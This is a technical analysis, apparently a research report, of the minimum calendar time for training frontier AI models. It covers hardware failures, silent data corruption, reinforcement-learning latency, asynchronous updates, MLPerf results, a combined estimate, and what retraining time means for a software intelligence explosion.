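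For larger clusters, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates how much useful work a cluster would do under three designs. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, about six times Llama 3's rate, so the second column gives the number of chips that would fail as often as each simulated cluster at Llama 3's rate.

| Failure every | Chips at Llama 3's rate | Whole run stops | Run continues on fewer chips | Eight groups that synchronise rarely |
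|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | 0.9 million | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 53 seconds | 3.5 million | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 13 seconds | 14 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The simulated pauses last tens of seconds, so even the first design recovers much faster than Meta's full restarts. The last design uses local updates, and its developers found no loss of quality when they trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with simulated failures.

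Another approach is to do the same work more than once. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives several groups of machines the same shares of each batch, so a step can finish even if one group fails. This takes two to three times the computation. In the paper's simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, it was 40–50% faster than ordinary replication. On the illustrative cluster, it would add at least 116 days of arithmetic to avoid a much smaller loss of time.

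The illustrative run would take 124 days at Gemini 2.5's 93%, 145 days at Meta's 80%, and about 263 days at 44%. Such a percentage should be applied only to a utilisation figure that excludes interruptions. The 41% that Meta reports for Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs excludes them, so with over 90% effective time, overall utilisation averaged at least 37%.

### Slow chips

A slow chip can waste more time than a broken one, because the run continues and nothing forces anyone to look for the fault. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a single slow machine could hold back thousands of GPUs. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

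Finding the slow chip is difficult because all the chips appear to slow down together. Meta's monitoring software looks for a GPU with an unusually low total communication time. That GPU is probably causing the delay, because the last chip to reach an exchange spends the least time waiting in it. In one ByteDance run, a diagnostic program caused the slowdown by accidentally removing a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed constant.

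Google DeepMind tested infrequent synchronisation with slow chips by training a small model on eight groups of mixed TPU generations, the slowest at least 18% behind the fastest. When every group waited for the others at each exchange, the chips were busy 84% of the time. Without waiting, they were busy 100% of the time, but the model's average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. With a short grace period, the chips were still busy 100% of the time and the model scored 55.3.

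### Silent errors

Sometimes a chip returns a wrong number without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large runs to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. The all-reduce spreads these errors by adding the wrong number into the gradient that every copy of the model uses.

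Silent data corruption is rare, but it takes much longer to trace than ordinary failures. It caused 6 of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions and 37 of the 678 in Meta's later job. Meta traced those 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Google expected silent data corruption to affect its first Gemini run every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023).

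If an error goes unnoticed for three hours, every checkpoint saved in that time may contain the damage, and the developer has to return to an older one. Saxena and colleagues show that when detection is very slow, the best interval between saves is at least as long as the detection time, no matter how little time a save takes.

The most effective remedy so far is to repeat suspicious steps immediately. The Gemini 2.5 system recomputed any step with odd measurements and compared the results chip by chip, which usually identified a faulty chip within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware errors, or about one error per 6,700 training steps. At the same rates, the illustrative run of 4 million steps would have 600 real errors and 10,000 repeated steps, which would take about seven hours. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability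 Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected errors into models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The harm included sudden jumps in the loss and lasting changes to the weights, and recomputing the latest step could undo most of it.

Constant protection takes more time. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in the forward pass did the most lasting damage when they occurred in the part of attention that decides which tokens to draw on. Recomputing that part and monitoring the rest added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time of two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The same overhead would add 2 to 8 days to the illustrative run. Google's Ironwood chip avoids the delay by repeating a random sample of operations when part of the chip would otherwise be idle, and this has found faulty chips that every other test missed.

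No one knows how many errors escape all of these checks. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of faults, and Google's figure of one step in 6,700 includes only errors that disturbed a measurement enough to trigger a repeat.

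## Reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining

After pretraining, a frontier model of 2026 goes through reinforcement learning, where each weight update depends on scored attempts at tasks such as fixing a bug. Most published experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. A model may go through several stages of reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA trained that fairly small model on human feedback and then, in several further stages, on tasks that need many tool calls.

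Few developers publish how much compute the stages after pretraining take, and the published figures differ widely. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 reasoning model reports about 147,000 GPU-hours for the work after pretraining, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for the model R1 started from. The longest stage used 512 GPUs for about eight days. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Reinforcement learning would add about six days of arithmetic to the illustrative run at DeepSeek's ratio, or 116 days at xAI's.

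### Why an update has to wait

Unlike in pretraining, the model has to write the text it learns from, one token at a time. More chips can produce more attempts side by side, but they can't bring forward the end of any single attempt. If every round of attempts has to use the newest weights, then

sequential time = rounds × (tokens per attempt / generation speed + tool time + scoring and update time)

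If a reinforcement learning run has 1,000 rounds, and each attempt is 100,000 tokens long and generated at 100 tokens per second, generation takes 1,000 seconds per round and 11.6 days in total. These three inputs are assumed round numbers. At 1,000 tokens per second, the total would be 28 hours.

Latency hardly mattered in pretraining, but here it limits how fast the model can generate tokens. The illustrative model needs a forward pass through all 100 layers for every token. With two matrix multiplications per layer at 9 microseconds each, a pass takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, which allows about 560 tokens per second. At that speed, the 1,000 rounds would take 2.1 days, while the waits in 4 million steps of pretraining total 4 hours. Developers can generate more than one token per pass with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks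 them all in a single pass.

Tools add time that faster chips don't remove. A coding agent that runs a test suite has to wait for the result before it decides what to do next. With 80 tool calls per attempt at an assumed ten seconds each, the agent would spend 800 seconds waiting. Scoring can be slow too. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes code and tool-use training in which running external programs took most of the scoring time, so CPUs scored finished attempts while the GPUs kept generating new ones.

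### Published update counts and speeds

For a large model under load, 100 tokens per second is optimistic. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives a provisional figure of 50 tokens per second per user for Kimi K3, a large open model, on 32 Vera Rubin chips handling 1,024 requests at once. A system of 48 GB300 chips reached 56 tokens per second per user, but with only 48 requests at once. At 50 tokens per second, the 1,000 assumed rounds take 23 days. A developer could get faster answers by giving each chip fewer requests, but the chips would produce fewer tokens overall.

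Published update counts come mostly from small experiments. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 80 updates on software tasks, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) used 200 updates for an agent that works in a computer terminal and 800 for mathematics. The last column of the table assumes that at least one attempt in every round reaches the length limit.

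| Experiment | Updates | Length limit | Generation time at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 80 | 128,000 tokens | 2.4 days |
| Terminal, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* | 200 | 65,536 tokens | 3.0 days |
| Mathematics, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* | 800 | 4,096 tokens | 18 hours |

These are upper estimates, because the limits for coding and terminal work include tool output, which the model reads but doesn't write. The actual coding runs took 21 to 50 hours on eight GPUs, or 16 to 38 minutes per update. Updates are much faster when attempts are short. *CodeGrep* (2026), which trained a model to search code with two or three rounds of tool use, completed 897 updates in about 27 hours on eight GPUs, or less than two minutes per update.

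Frontier developers rarely publish such counts. A thousand rounds is consistent with the small experiments, but a frontier model has to learn many more kinds of task and could easily need ten times as many rounds.

### More attempts per update

A larger batch should reduce the number of rounds, as it does in pretraining, until it reaches a critical size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for that size at Tencent by training a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters on mathematics problems. They varied the batch from 512 to 32,768 attempts per update and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. From 512 to 8,192 attempts, the model learned about equally well from the same total number of attempts, so each doubling of the batch roughly halved the number of updates needed.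 At 16,384 and above, it learned less per attempt. The gradient also stopped shrinking as fast as pure noise would, which suggests that averaging over more attempts had little noise left to remove.

The learning rate has to change with the batch size. When the Tencent team doubled the batch size and kept the learning rate the same, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score.

A bigger batch can also save time on a fixed set of chips, for a reason that doesn't apply to pretraining. To produce the next token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory once, no matter how many attempts it is extending. Quadrupling the batch raised the number of tokens generated per second by up to 2.29 times. In the GRPO runs, larger batches cut the time to a target score by up to 29%. The gain comes from using the chips better, since individual attempts don't get any faster.

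In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found that larger batches start to waste attempts sooner. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and fitted the pretraining formula for data against batch size, counting attempts instead of tokens. When they took eight optimizer steps on each set of attempts, a common practice because generation takes so much compute, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 attempts to about 2,000 as they raised the learning rate tenfold. Even with a single step per set, a batch of 4,096 needed 20–45% more attempts than a batch of 512. This is still a good trade for a developer whose chips are mostly waiting, because 45% more attempts in batches eight times as large means 5.5 times fewer rounds.

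Another way to get more from each round is to add a critic, a second model that learns to predict the score an attempt will get. A critic reduces the noise in the gradient, so the model learns more from a batch of the same size. But according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a critic that predicts badly can also bias the updates, and extra attempts don't correct that bias.

If the illustrative model were also limited to 8,192 attempts per update, the 100,000-chip cluster would be idle for nine tenths of each round. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the arithmetic for one update takes 82 seconds on the whole cluster. Generation needs only the forward pass, a third of the arithmetic, so it would take another 27 seconds if chips did it as efficiently as training. Each round would last about 1,080 seconds, and 1,000 rounds would take 12.5 days but use only about 1% as much compute as pretraining.

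A developer who wanted to match the pretraining compute, as xAI apparently did, would need about 90 times as much. Using it for extra rounds would take three years, while using it for bigger batches would mean 740,000 attempts per update, far more than in any of these experiments. The critical batch size could well be larger for a frontier model trained on many kinds of task at once, since McCandlish and colleagues measured a critical size of at least 10 million observations for their Dota 2 agent. But the evidence for language models comes mostly from small models doing mathematics.

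### Updating while attempts are still running

Asynchronous reinforcement learning is the main way to avoid the wait. Some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the weights as soon as enough attempts have finished. The generating chips load the new weights at intervals. By the time an attempt is used in an update, the model that generated it is slightly out of date. The attempt's lag, or staleness, is the number of updates made since it was generated.

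Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured the time saved by asynchronous updates and the harm they caused at ByteDance. On six GPUs, an ordinary synchronous update took 97 seconds and an asynchronous one took 26. The table shows each method's average accuracy on six mathematics competitions at its best point within 300 updates. The second column is for an 8-billion-parameter model answering directly, and the third is for a 4-billion-parameter model that could run code.

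| Method | Without tools | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, all attempts used | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, oldest attempts dropped | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Asynchronous, adjusted filter | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Plain asynchronous training was nearly four times faster per update but gave much worse models, especially with tools. Part of the lag was avoidable, because the generating chips produced attempts faster than the training chips could use them, and finished attempts aged in a queue. Dropping the surplus attempts prevented most of the loss in quality.

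Dropping attempts purely by age skews training toward easier problems, because long attempts are older when they finish and tend to be on hard problems. The adjusted filter uses the newer weights to recalculate how likely the already written tokens are. If the probabilities have hardly changed, the filter mostly ignores the time spent writing the attempt. With this filter, the method matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time, which is a better measure of the saving than the raw fourfold speed-up.

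Other systems handle the slowest attempts differently. Li, Ling and colleagues describe APRIL, which pauses unfinished attempts when an update is due and resumes them in a later round, and AReaL, which limits how far generation can run ahead of training. DORA allows a fixed range of model versions and moves on only after every attempt from the oldest version has arrived, so one very slow attempt can still delay it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared a method that generates a large batch and then takes several updates from it with one that runs generation and training continuously. Both reached about the same final performance, but the continuous method reached it sooner because the chips were idle less.

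Plain asynchronous training can collapse if the weights are refreshed too rarely. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight refreshes for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Some runs collapsed, meaning their scores dropped suddenly and severely. The highest safe learning rate was inversely proportional to the refresh interval. At a learning rate of 2e-7, runs that refreshed every 8 updates were stable and runs that refreshed every 16 collapsed. Halving the learning rate made an interval of 16 safe, but runs with an interval of 32 still collapsed.

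If the same rule applies to lag caused by long attempts, it undoes much of the benefit. When a developer updates the weights twice as often but attempts take as long as before, the lag doubles, the learning rate has to halve, and the weights move no further per hour. Long attempts would then still limit the speed of learning, much as old gradients do in asynchronous pretraining.

Methods that correct for the lag seem to avoid this, at least in part. *GAC* (2026) reports 53.7% average accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model at a lag of 16 updates, against 53.8% for synchronous training. Its method also stayed stable at a lag of 32, where uncorrected GRPO collapsed. *COPC* (2026) gives less weight to tokens that the current model is unlikely to generate. Its gains lasted at a lag of 64 updates, and it ran 1.7 times faster than synchronous training.

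The illustrative run may not need to go that far. Each round takes the full cluster about 110 seconds of arithmetic, or about 330 if generation needs three times as many chip-hours as training, the split that Li, Ling and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model. Asynchronous training could then make 1,000 updates in 1.3 to 3.8 days instead of 12.5. A 1,000-second attempt would span three to nine updates, a shorter lag than the corrected methods handled on small models. Nobody has published a comparison at the trillion-parameter scale, so applying those results here is an extrapolation, but the shorter lag leaves some margin for error.

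### The MLPerf benchmark for reinforcement learning

In November 2026 MLPerf included its first test of reinforcement learning with agents. It measures how long Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, takes to reach 69% accuracy on coding tasks. NVIDIA had the fastest result. Google and CoreWeave also published times.

| System | Chips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, GB200 | 256 | 22.78 |
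| Google, Ironwood | 640 | 18.02 |
| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 10.44 |

These results suggest that reinforcement learning is much harder to speed up by adding chips than pretraining is. NVIDIA used four times as many chips as CoreWeave, and it puts each Vera Rubin chip at 1.4 times the speed of a GB300 on this test, so perfect scaling would have made its run at least 5.6 times faster, but it was only 2.2 times faster. On the DeepSeek-V3 pretraining test, the same chips achieved 97% of perfect scaling when their number rose from 256 to 1,024. The comparison between the two companies is rough because they ran different software, and NVIDIA measured the 1.4 figure on only 64 chips.

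Google ran generation and learning at the same time, and its training chips spent under 3% of the time waiting. Its model finished at 76.5% accuracy, well past the target. Accuracy may have risen a lot between checks, in which case the measured time depends partly on when the checks happened.

The benchmark leaves out most of what would make a frontier run slow. In 10.44 minutes, a model that generates 50 tokens per second can produce about 31,000 tokens in sequence, and even at 200 tokens per second the total is only about 125,000. The test therefore can't contain many successive rounds of long attempts. It covers one kind of task and stops at a fixed score, whereas developers keep training for as long as the model improves. It also starts with a pretrained model, with settings that the companies have had time to tune.

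### Failed starts, evaluation and safety testing

Finding those settings can take longer than the final run. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, a run could improve for 320 updates before collapsing. At 1,000 seconds per update, that is 3.7 days before anyone knows the settings are bad. They recommend a coarse search for safe settings, followed by a test over the full planned length. The tests can run in parallel if there are spare chips, but a full-length test takes at least as long as the final run. A developer who already knew the right settings could skip this work, but a developer training a new model at a new scale doesn't know them, so an estimate that assumes a single clean run also assumes that a lot of work was done beforehand.

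Developers choose when to stop training. NVIDIA's extra training on tool use raised Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's score on one benchmark from 48 to 56. Further training kept improving the partial scores but not the official one, and NVIDIA leaves open whether a longer run would eventually have helped. The researchers who used CPUs for scoring stopped their 8-billion-parameter runs after 40 hours.

Evaluation can be quick. Test tasks are independent, so with enough chips the whole set takes about as long as the slowest attempt. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about half an hour at 50 tokens per second. Developers can also evaluate during training. In the software experiment with 80 updates, the researchers tested the model on 100 tasks every ten updates and kept the copy that did best.

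Safety testing before release varies most in calendar time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that one tester had had six months to examine GPT-4, while some testers of o3, a later OpenAI model, had less than a week. Automated tests technically need only hours. People looking for dangerous behaviour that no existing test covers need much longer, and the developer or a regulator decides how long they get. Some testing can start on earlier copies of the model while training continues, but the final weights may behave differently. If testers find a serious fault, the model also needs more training. Another 100 rounds at 1,000 seconds each would take 28 hours, and then the testers would have to check the new version.

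## Combining the limits into one estimate

The limits described so far come in different units: days, numbers of chips and seconds per step. To get one estimate for a given run on a given cluster, apply them in this order:

1. Find the compute-limited time: 6 × active parameters × tokens, divided by the number of chips times the speed each sustains.
2. Compare the cluster with the largest efficient cluster for that run. If the cluster is bigger, multiply the time by the cube root of the ratio, because utilisation falls at about that rate.
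3. Find the latency-limited time: steps × 4 × layers × latency.
4. Take the larger of the two times.
5. Add the time lost to hardware failures.
6. Add reinforcement learning, which has to wait for pretraining to end, and any testing before release.

Step 4 uses the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can work on one slice of the batch while a message about another slice is on its way. If the two times are nearly equal, the overlap will be imperfect and the real time will fall between the larger time and the sum.

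### Three cases

The table shows the results of the procedure for the illustrative run on 100,000 accelerators, the same run on a million, and a run with a hundredth of the compute on 100,000 accelerators. The smaller run keeps the ratio of 59 tokens per active parameter, so it trains a 170-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. All three use 100 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds and 25 million tokens per batch.

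| | 1e27 FLOP, 100,000 chips | 1e27 FLOP, a million chips | 1e25 FLOP, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-limited time | 116 days | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| Largest efficient cluster | 820,000 chips | 820,000 chips | 82,000 chips |
| Time adjusted for cluster size | 116 days | 12.3 days | 30 hours |
| Latency-limited time | 4 hours | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
| With a 30-second pause per failure | 118 days | 14.6 days | 30 hours |
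| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 updates | 1.3 to 12.5 days | 1.3 to 11.7 days | 1.3 to 11.7 days |
| Total before testing | 119 to 130 days | 16 to 26 days | 2.5 to 13 days |
| Binding limit | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, with data movement close behind | Writing speed in reinforcement learning |

The cluster sizes assume eight-GPU servers with H100-era links. With racks of 72 GPUs, the same formula allows more than ten times as many chips. The reinforcement learning row assumes each attempt takes 1,000 seconds to write. The low figure is for asynchronous updates, and the high figure is for updates that wait for every attempt. Using ten times as many chips lowers the high figure by less than a day.

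The million-chip case is close to existing hardware. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, from November 2026, reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 accelerators. If all 550,000 sustained the illustrative speed, they would do the arithmetic in 21 days.

The second and third columns are probably too optimistic about pretraining, because both require a full optimizer step every quarter of a second. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) simulated how short a step could get on H100s, regardless of efficiency. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and each batch had 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For the largest model, the most efficient arrangement used 4,096 GPUs and took 2.10 seconds per step. Using eight times as many GPUs cut this to 0.56 seconds, and adding more did not help. The shortest steps for the four model sizes ranged from 0.22 to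 0.70 seconds. These times are projections from a model of communication delays, and nobody has tested them in an end-to-end run.

If a step can't take less than 0.56 seconds, the million-chip run needs 26 days of pretraining and the small run needs 2.6 days, about twice the figures in the table. The MLPerf results give a similar estimate. With a quarter-second step, each chip does about as much arithmetic per step as it would in a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark run on 55,000 chips. Between 2,048 and 8,192 GB300 chips, that benchmark dropped to 68% of perfect scaling. Extending the decline to 55,000 chips with the cube-root rule gives about 36%, which means 32 days for the million-chip run and 3.2 days for the small one. The agreement may be partly luck, since one estimate comes from a simulation of older chips and the other extrapolates to almost seven times as many chips as the largest GB300 run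 used.

### Where waiting overtakes arithmetic

Both the compute-limited and the latency-limited time are the number of steps multiplied by a time per step. The arithmetic in one step takes 6 × active parameters × batch size / cluster speed, and the waits take 4 × layers × latency. The two are equal when

active parameters = 4 × layers × latency × cluster speed / (6 × batch size)

For the illustrative cluster, which sustains 1e20 FLOP per second, this gives 2.4 billion active parameters at 25 million tokens per batch. For a cluster ten times faster, it gives 24 billion. On each cluster, only a model larger than the given size would spend more time computing than waiting.

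The number of training tokens cancels out if the batch size is fixed, because more text only adds steps, each with the same arithmetic and the same waits. A 2.4-billion-parameter model is therefore at the crossover however long it trains. (At 59 tokens per parameter, it would finish in about 20 seconds.) If a developer uses the extra text to justify a larger batch, each step contains more arithmetic and the crossover moves to a smaller model.

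Chips begin to sit idle well before the crossover, because data movement becomes a problem first. With H100-era links, 100,000 illustrative accelerators are too many for a model with fewer than about 200 billion active parameters. With 72-GPU racks, that threshold is about 14 billion. The 1.7-trillion-parameter model is above both thresholds, and the cluster would have to be 700 times faster before latency set the length of its run.

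### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input of the illustrative run at a time and gives the resulting pretraining time on its cluster. The baseline is 116 days, and only the row on failures accounts for them.

| Input | Slow setting | Time | Fast setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned to the run | 40,000 | 289 days | all 100,000 | 116 days |
| Utilisation | 18%, as for Beam | 257 days | 42%, best of the small dense runs | 110 days |
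| Number format | 16-bit | 116 days | 4-bit at twice the speed | 58 days |
| Better algorithms before the start | none | 116 days | one year's progress | 39 days (19 to 58) |
| Share of time spent training | 44%, Meta with full restarts | 263 days | 98%, short pauses | 118 days |
| Tokens per batch | 100 million | 150 days | 4 million | 117 days |
| Layers | 180 | 116 days | 50 | 116 days |
| Latency | 65 microseconds | 116 days | 0.9 microseconds | 116 days |

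Among the fast settings, better algorithms shorten the run most, and Epoch AI's uncertainty about their rate of progress covers a threefold range. The fast settings for utilisation, number format, algorithms and failures would together cut the run to about 19 days, if the gains multiply. Layers and latency have no effect here, because even with both at their slow settings the latency-limited time is only 52 hours.

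The utilisation figures in the table can also change with software. Hardwareluxx reports that software changes raised NVIDIA's benchmark speeds by 20% to 85% on the same hardware, depending on the model. An 85% gain would raise Beam's utilisation from 18% to about 33%.

The batch size row is the most likely to be wrong. The 150 days come from the steps-versus-data curve, using the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' law. The same curve gives about 125 days at 25 million tokens per batch, because the 116-day starting point leaves out the extra text that this batch needs. The 117 days assume that the cluster can complete a 4-million-token step in 0.4 seconds. If Min's floor of 0.56 seconds applies, 25 million steps take 162 days, and sequential steps become the binding limit even on this cluster.

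A developer without enough text might have to use such a small batch. Min studied training that passes over the same text many times, and found that it works best with smaller batches than ordinary training. If the illustrative run's 100 trillion tokens were ten passes over 10 trillion, Min's fitted formula would give a best batch of about 4 million tokens. This is weak evidence, because the fit has only twelve data points, all from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

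Batch size matters more on the million-chip cluster, which is 7.6 times the largest size that would be efficient with a 4-million-token batch. Pretraining would take about 23 days at that batch size, 13 days at 25 million tokens and 15 days at 100 million, including the time to process the extra text that larger batches need.

Reinforcement learning could add more time than any of this. With 10,000 updates instead of 1,000, it would take 13 days if the updates are asynchronous and 125 days, longer than pretraining, if each update waits for every attempt to finish.

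### Published estimates

Few people have published a minimum time for a particular run. The table lists their answers alongside the illustrative run. The six-year figure is Min's longer estimate with Min's shortest-step speed-up applied. The Erdil and Schneider-Joseph row is their three-month limit scaled down to 1e27 FLOP.

| Estimate | Compute | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamy-Poirier, standard methods | 6.2e24 FLOP | 35,840 A100s | 13 days |
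| Lamy-Poirier, new methods | 6.2e24 FLOP | 38,640 A100s | 6.8 days |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, at peak speed | 1e27 FLOP | about 570,000 H100s | 20 days |
| Min, most efficient arrangement | 9e26 FLOP | 6,144 H100s | 22.6 years |
| Min, shortest step | 9e26 FLOP | about 49,000 H100s | 6 years |
| Illustrative run | 1e27 FLOP | 100,000 accelerators | 116 days |

#### Lamy-Poirier's two weeks

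In 2021, Lamy-Poirier calculated that training a dense model with 1.26 trillion parameters and 160 layers on A100 GPUs would take at least about two weeks with standard methods, because the GPUs would be idle half the time, mostly waiting for work to travel down the pipeline. Two changes halved the training time. In the first, each group of GPUs processes every microbatch for one layer before moving to the next, which spreads the exchange of gradients over most of the backward pass. In the second, the groups take layers in rotation, so the last group gets work after a few layers instead of after nearly all of them. By the same method, a model with 50 trillion parameters would take a year.

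Several assumptions behind these figures have changed. Lamy-Poirier let at most 16 GPUs share one weight matrix because NVLink could not connect more, but today's racks connect 72. Removing this limit in the same analysis raised the largest model trainable in a year from 50 trillion to 900 trillion parameters. The analysis also assumed a batch of about 6.2 million tokens, based on the cube-root growth that Kaplan and colleagues measured and a guess that GPT-3 had trained at its critical batch size. The baseline batch in NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* is four times larger.

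The amount of text matters most. Lamy-Poirier assumed 100,000 steps of 6.2 million tokens each, which is about 620 billion tokens, or half a token per parameter. That fitted the advice of the time, which was to train large models on little text. At the Chinchilla ratio, the model would need 25 trillion tokens and 41 times as many steps, so training would take about nine months instead of 6.8 days. Batches of 25 million tokens on four times as many GPUs would cut that to about 70 days. The estimate of a year for 50 trillion parameters is even less useful now, because 100,000 steps at the batch size from Lamy-Poirier's formula would provide only 0.04 tokens per parameter.

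Lamy-Poirier used the GPUs' peak speed and did not allow for inefficient software, which makes the times too short, as the paper acknowledges. But the calculation also counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, which makes the times longer. The extra FLOP cover results that the GPUs discard and compute again. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this recomputation is unnecessary on very large clusters, which have plenty of memory.

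#### Min's 22 years

Min's run uses almost the same compute as the illustrative one but takes about 70 times as long. It trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion different tokens and passes over them 214 times, because Min was looking for the lowest loss the data could give. At 6.3 million tokens per batch, that makes 340 million steps, 85 times as many as in the illustrative run. Each step is small, so only a few thousand GPUs can work on it efficiently. The number of passes and the batch size are extrapolations far beyond the experiments, and Min calls the result illustrative.

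Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a shorter time for the same run. It puts the shortest efficient step for such a model at about 0.23 seconds at 40% utilisation, assuming 75 layers. At that step time, the run would take about two and a half years on 28,000 H100s. The shortest steps from the two methods differ by a factor of about 2.4, which is small given how much both methods simplify. Under either method, two runs with the same total FLOP can have very different minimum times.

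### Mistakes that give the wrong minimum

#### Quoting the latency limit for a fixed cluster

Reaching the latency-limited time of 4 hours would take roughly 70 million accelerators, but the cluster has 100,000. Likewise, latency would allow a run of up to 2e31 FLOP in three months, but the arithmetic for that run would take about 6,300 years on the illustrative cluster.

#### Extrapolating from benchmark minutes

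In November 2026 Google trained the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark model to its target in 1.70 minutes on 8,192 chips. The benchmark covers only a small part of the model's full training run, which took DeepSeek 2.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to two weeks on 8,192 of the older GPUs it used.

Extrapolating the benchmark's scaling causes the opposite error, overstating the losses. Wccftech reports that the DeepSeek-V3 test ran only about 1.5 times faster on 8,192 GB300 chips than on 4,096. If every further doubling gave the same speedup, 100,000 chips would do the work of 38,000. But each chip in the illustrative run has as much work per step as a chip in a benchmark run on about 5,500 chips, so the losses should be much smaller.

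#### Raising the batch size without counting the extra data

On a fixed cluster, a batch twice as large takes twice as long to process, so the extra data that larger batches need makes the run longer. By the steps-versus-data curve, going from 25 million to 100 million tokens per batch would cut the illustrative run's steps by a factor of more than three but lengthen it from about 125 days to 150. *Power Lines* (2025), a study of how batch size should grow with training data, approximates training time as total FLOP divided by batch size, which implies that the largest possible batch finishes soonest even though it needs more data. This holds if the number of chips grows along with the batch.

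Li and colleagues, in their work on reinforcement learning at Tencent, give two conditions for a larger batch to save time in the usual way: enough extra hardware to keep each step as short as before, and a batch near or below the critical size. A fixed cluster that is already busy fails the first condition. Larger batches still saved time in their experiments because generating text in bigger batches used the same chips better.

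When a run repeats its text, extra passes may not make up for a large batch. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same billion tokens, tuning the settings separately for each batch size. The best loss was 2.977 with 64 sequences per batch (262,000 tokens), after 20 passes. With 512 sequences it was 3.124, after 8 passes, and further training made the model worse on text it had not seen. The noise in small batches seems to slow memorisation. DeepSeek's law, which assumes fresh text, gives a batch 4.7 times larger than the best one for this model.

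Min also compared batch sizes under a deadline. A large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss when there was time for 8,000 steps, but a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better when there was time for 32,000. With the longer deadline, using all the available GPUs would have produced a worse model.

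## What the limits mean for software-driven AI progress

The combined estimate is that a model the size of the illustrative run takes about four months to train, not counting testing. If AI systems did all the research in a software intelligence explosion and each generation took that long to train, finding better methods faster would soon stop speeding up progress.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this objection in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their toy example of an explosion, each doubling of the AI researchers' efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes three quarters as long. If the first doubling takes two months, the fifth takes 19 days, and the infinite series takes eight months. With a two-month training run after each doubling, the first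 five runs alone would take ten months.

Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They add that the length of a run is a compromise between finishing early and spending less on chips, and that fast progress would favour finishing early. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they consider the question open.

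### Six doublings instead of five

Davidson estimates how much retraining delays progress in a Forethought research note. He treats progress as two sequential steps, improving the software and retraining the model, so the pace doubles only when both take half as long. By his rough median estimate, AI software has to double about five times before research on it goes twice as fast. A sixth doubling halves the length of the training run, if the developer uses it to train an equally good model with half the compute. Each doubling of the pace then takes six software doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios most. If one software doubling would have been enough to double the pace, for example, retraining raises the number to two.

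The figure of five comes from a formula that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out:

doublings of pace per software doubling = p × (1 − 1/r)

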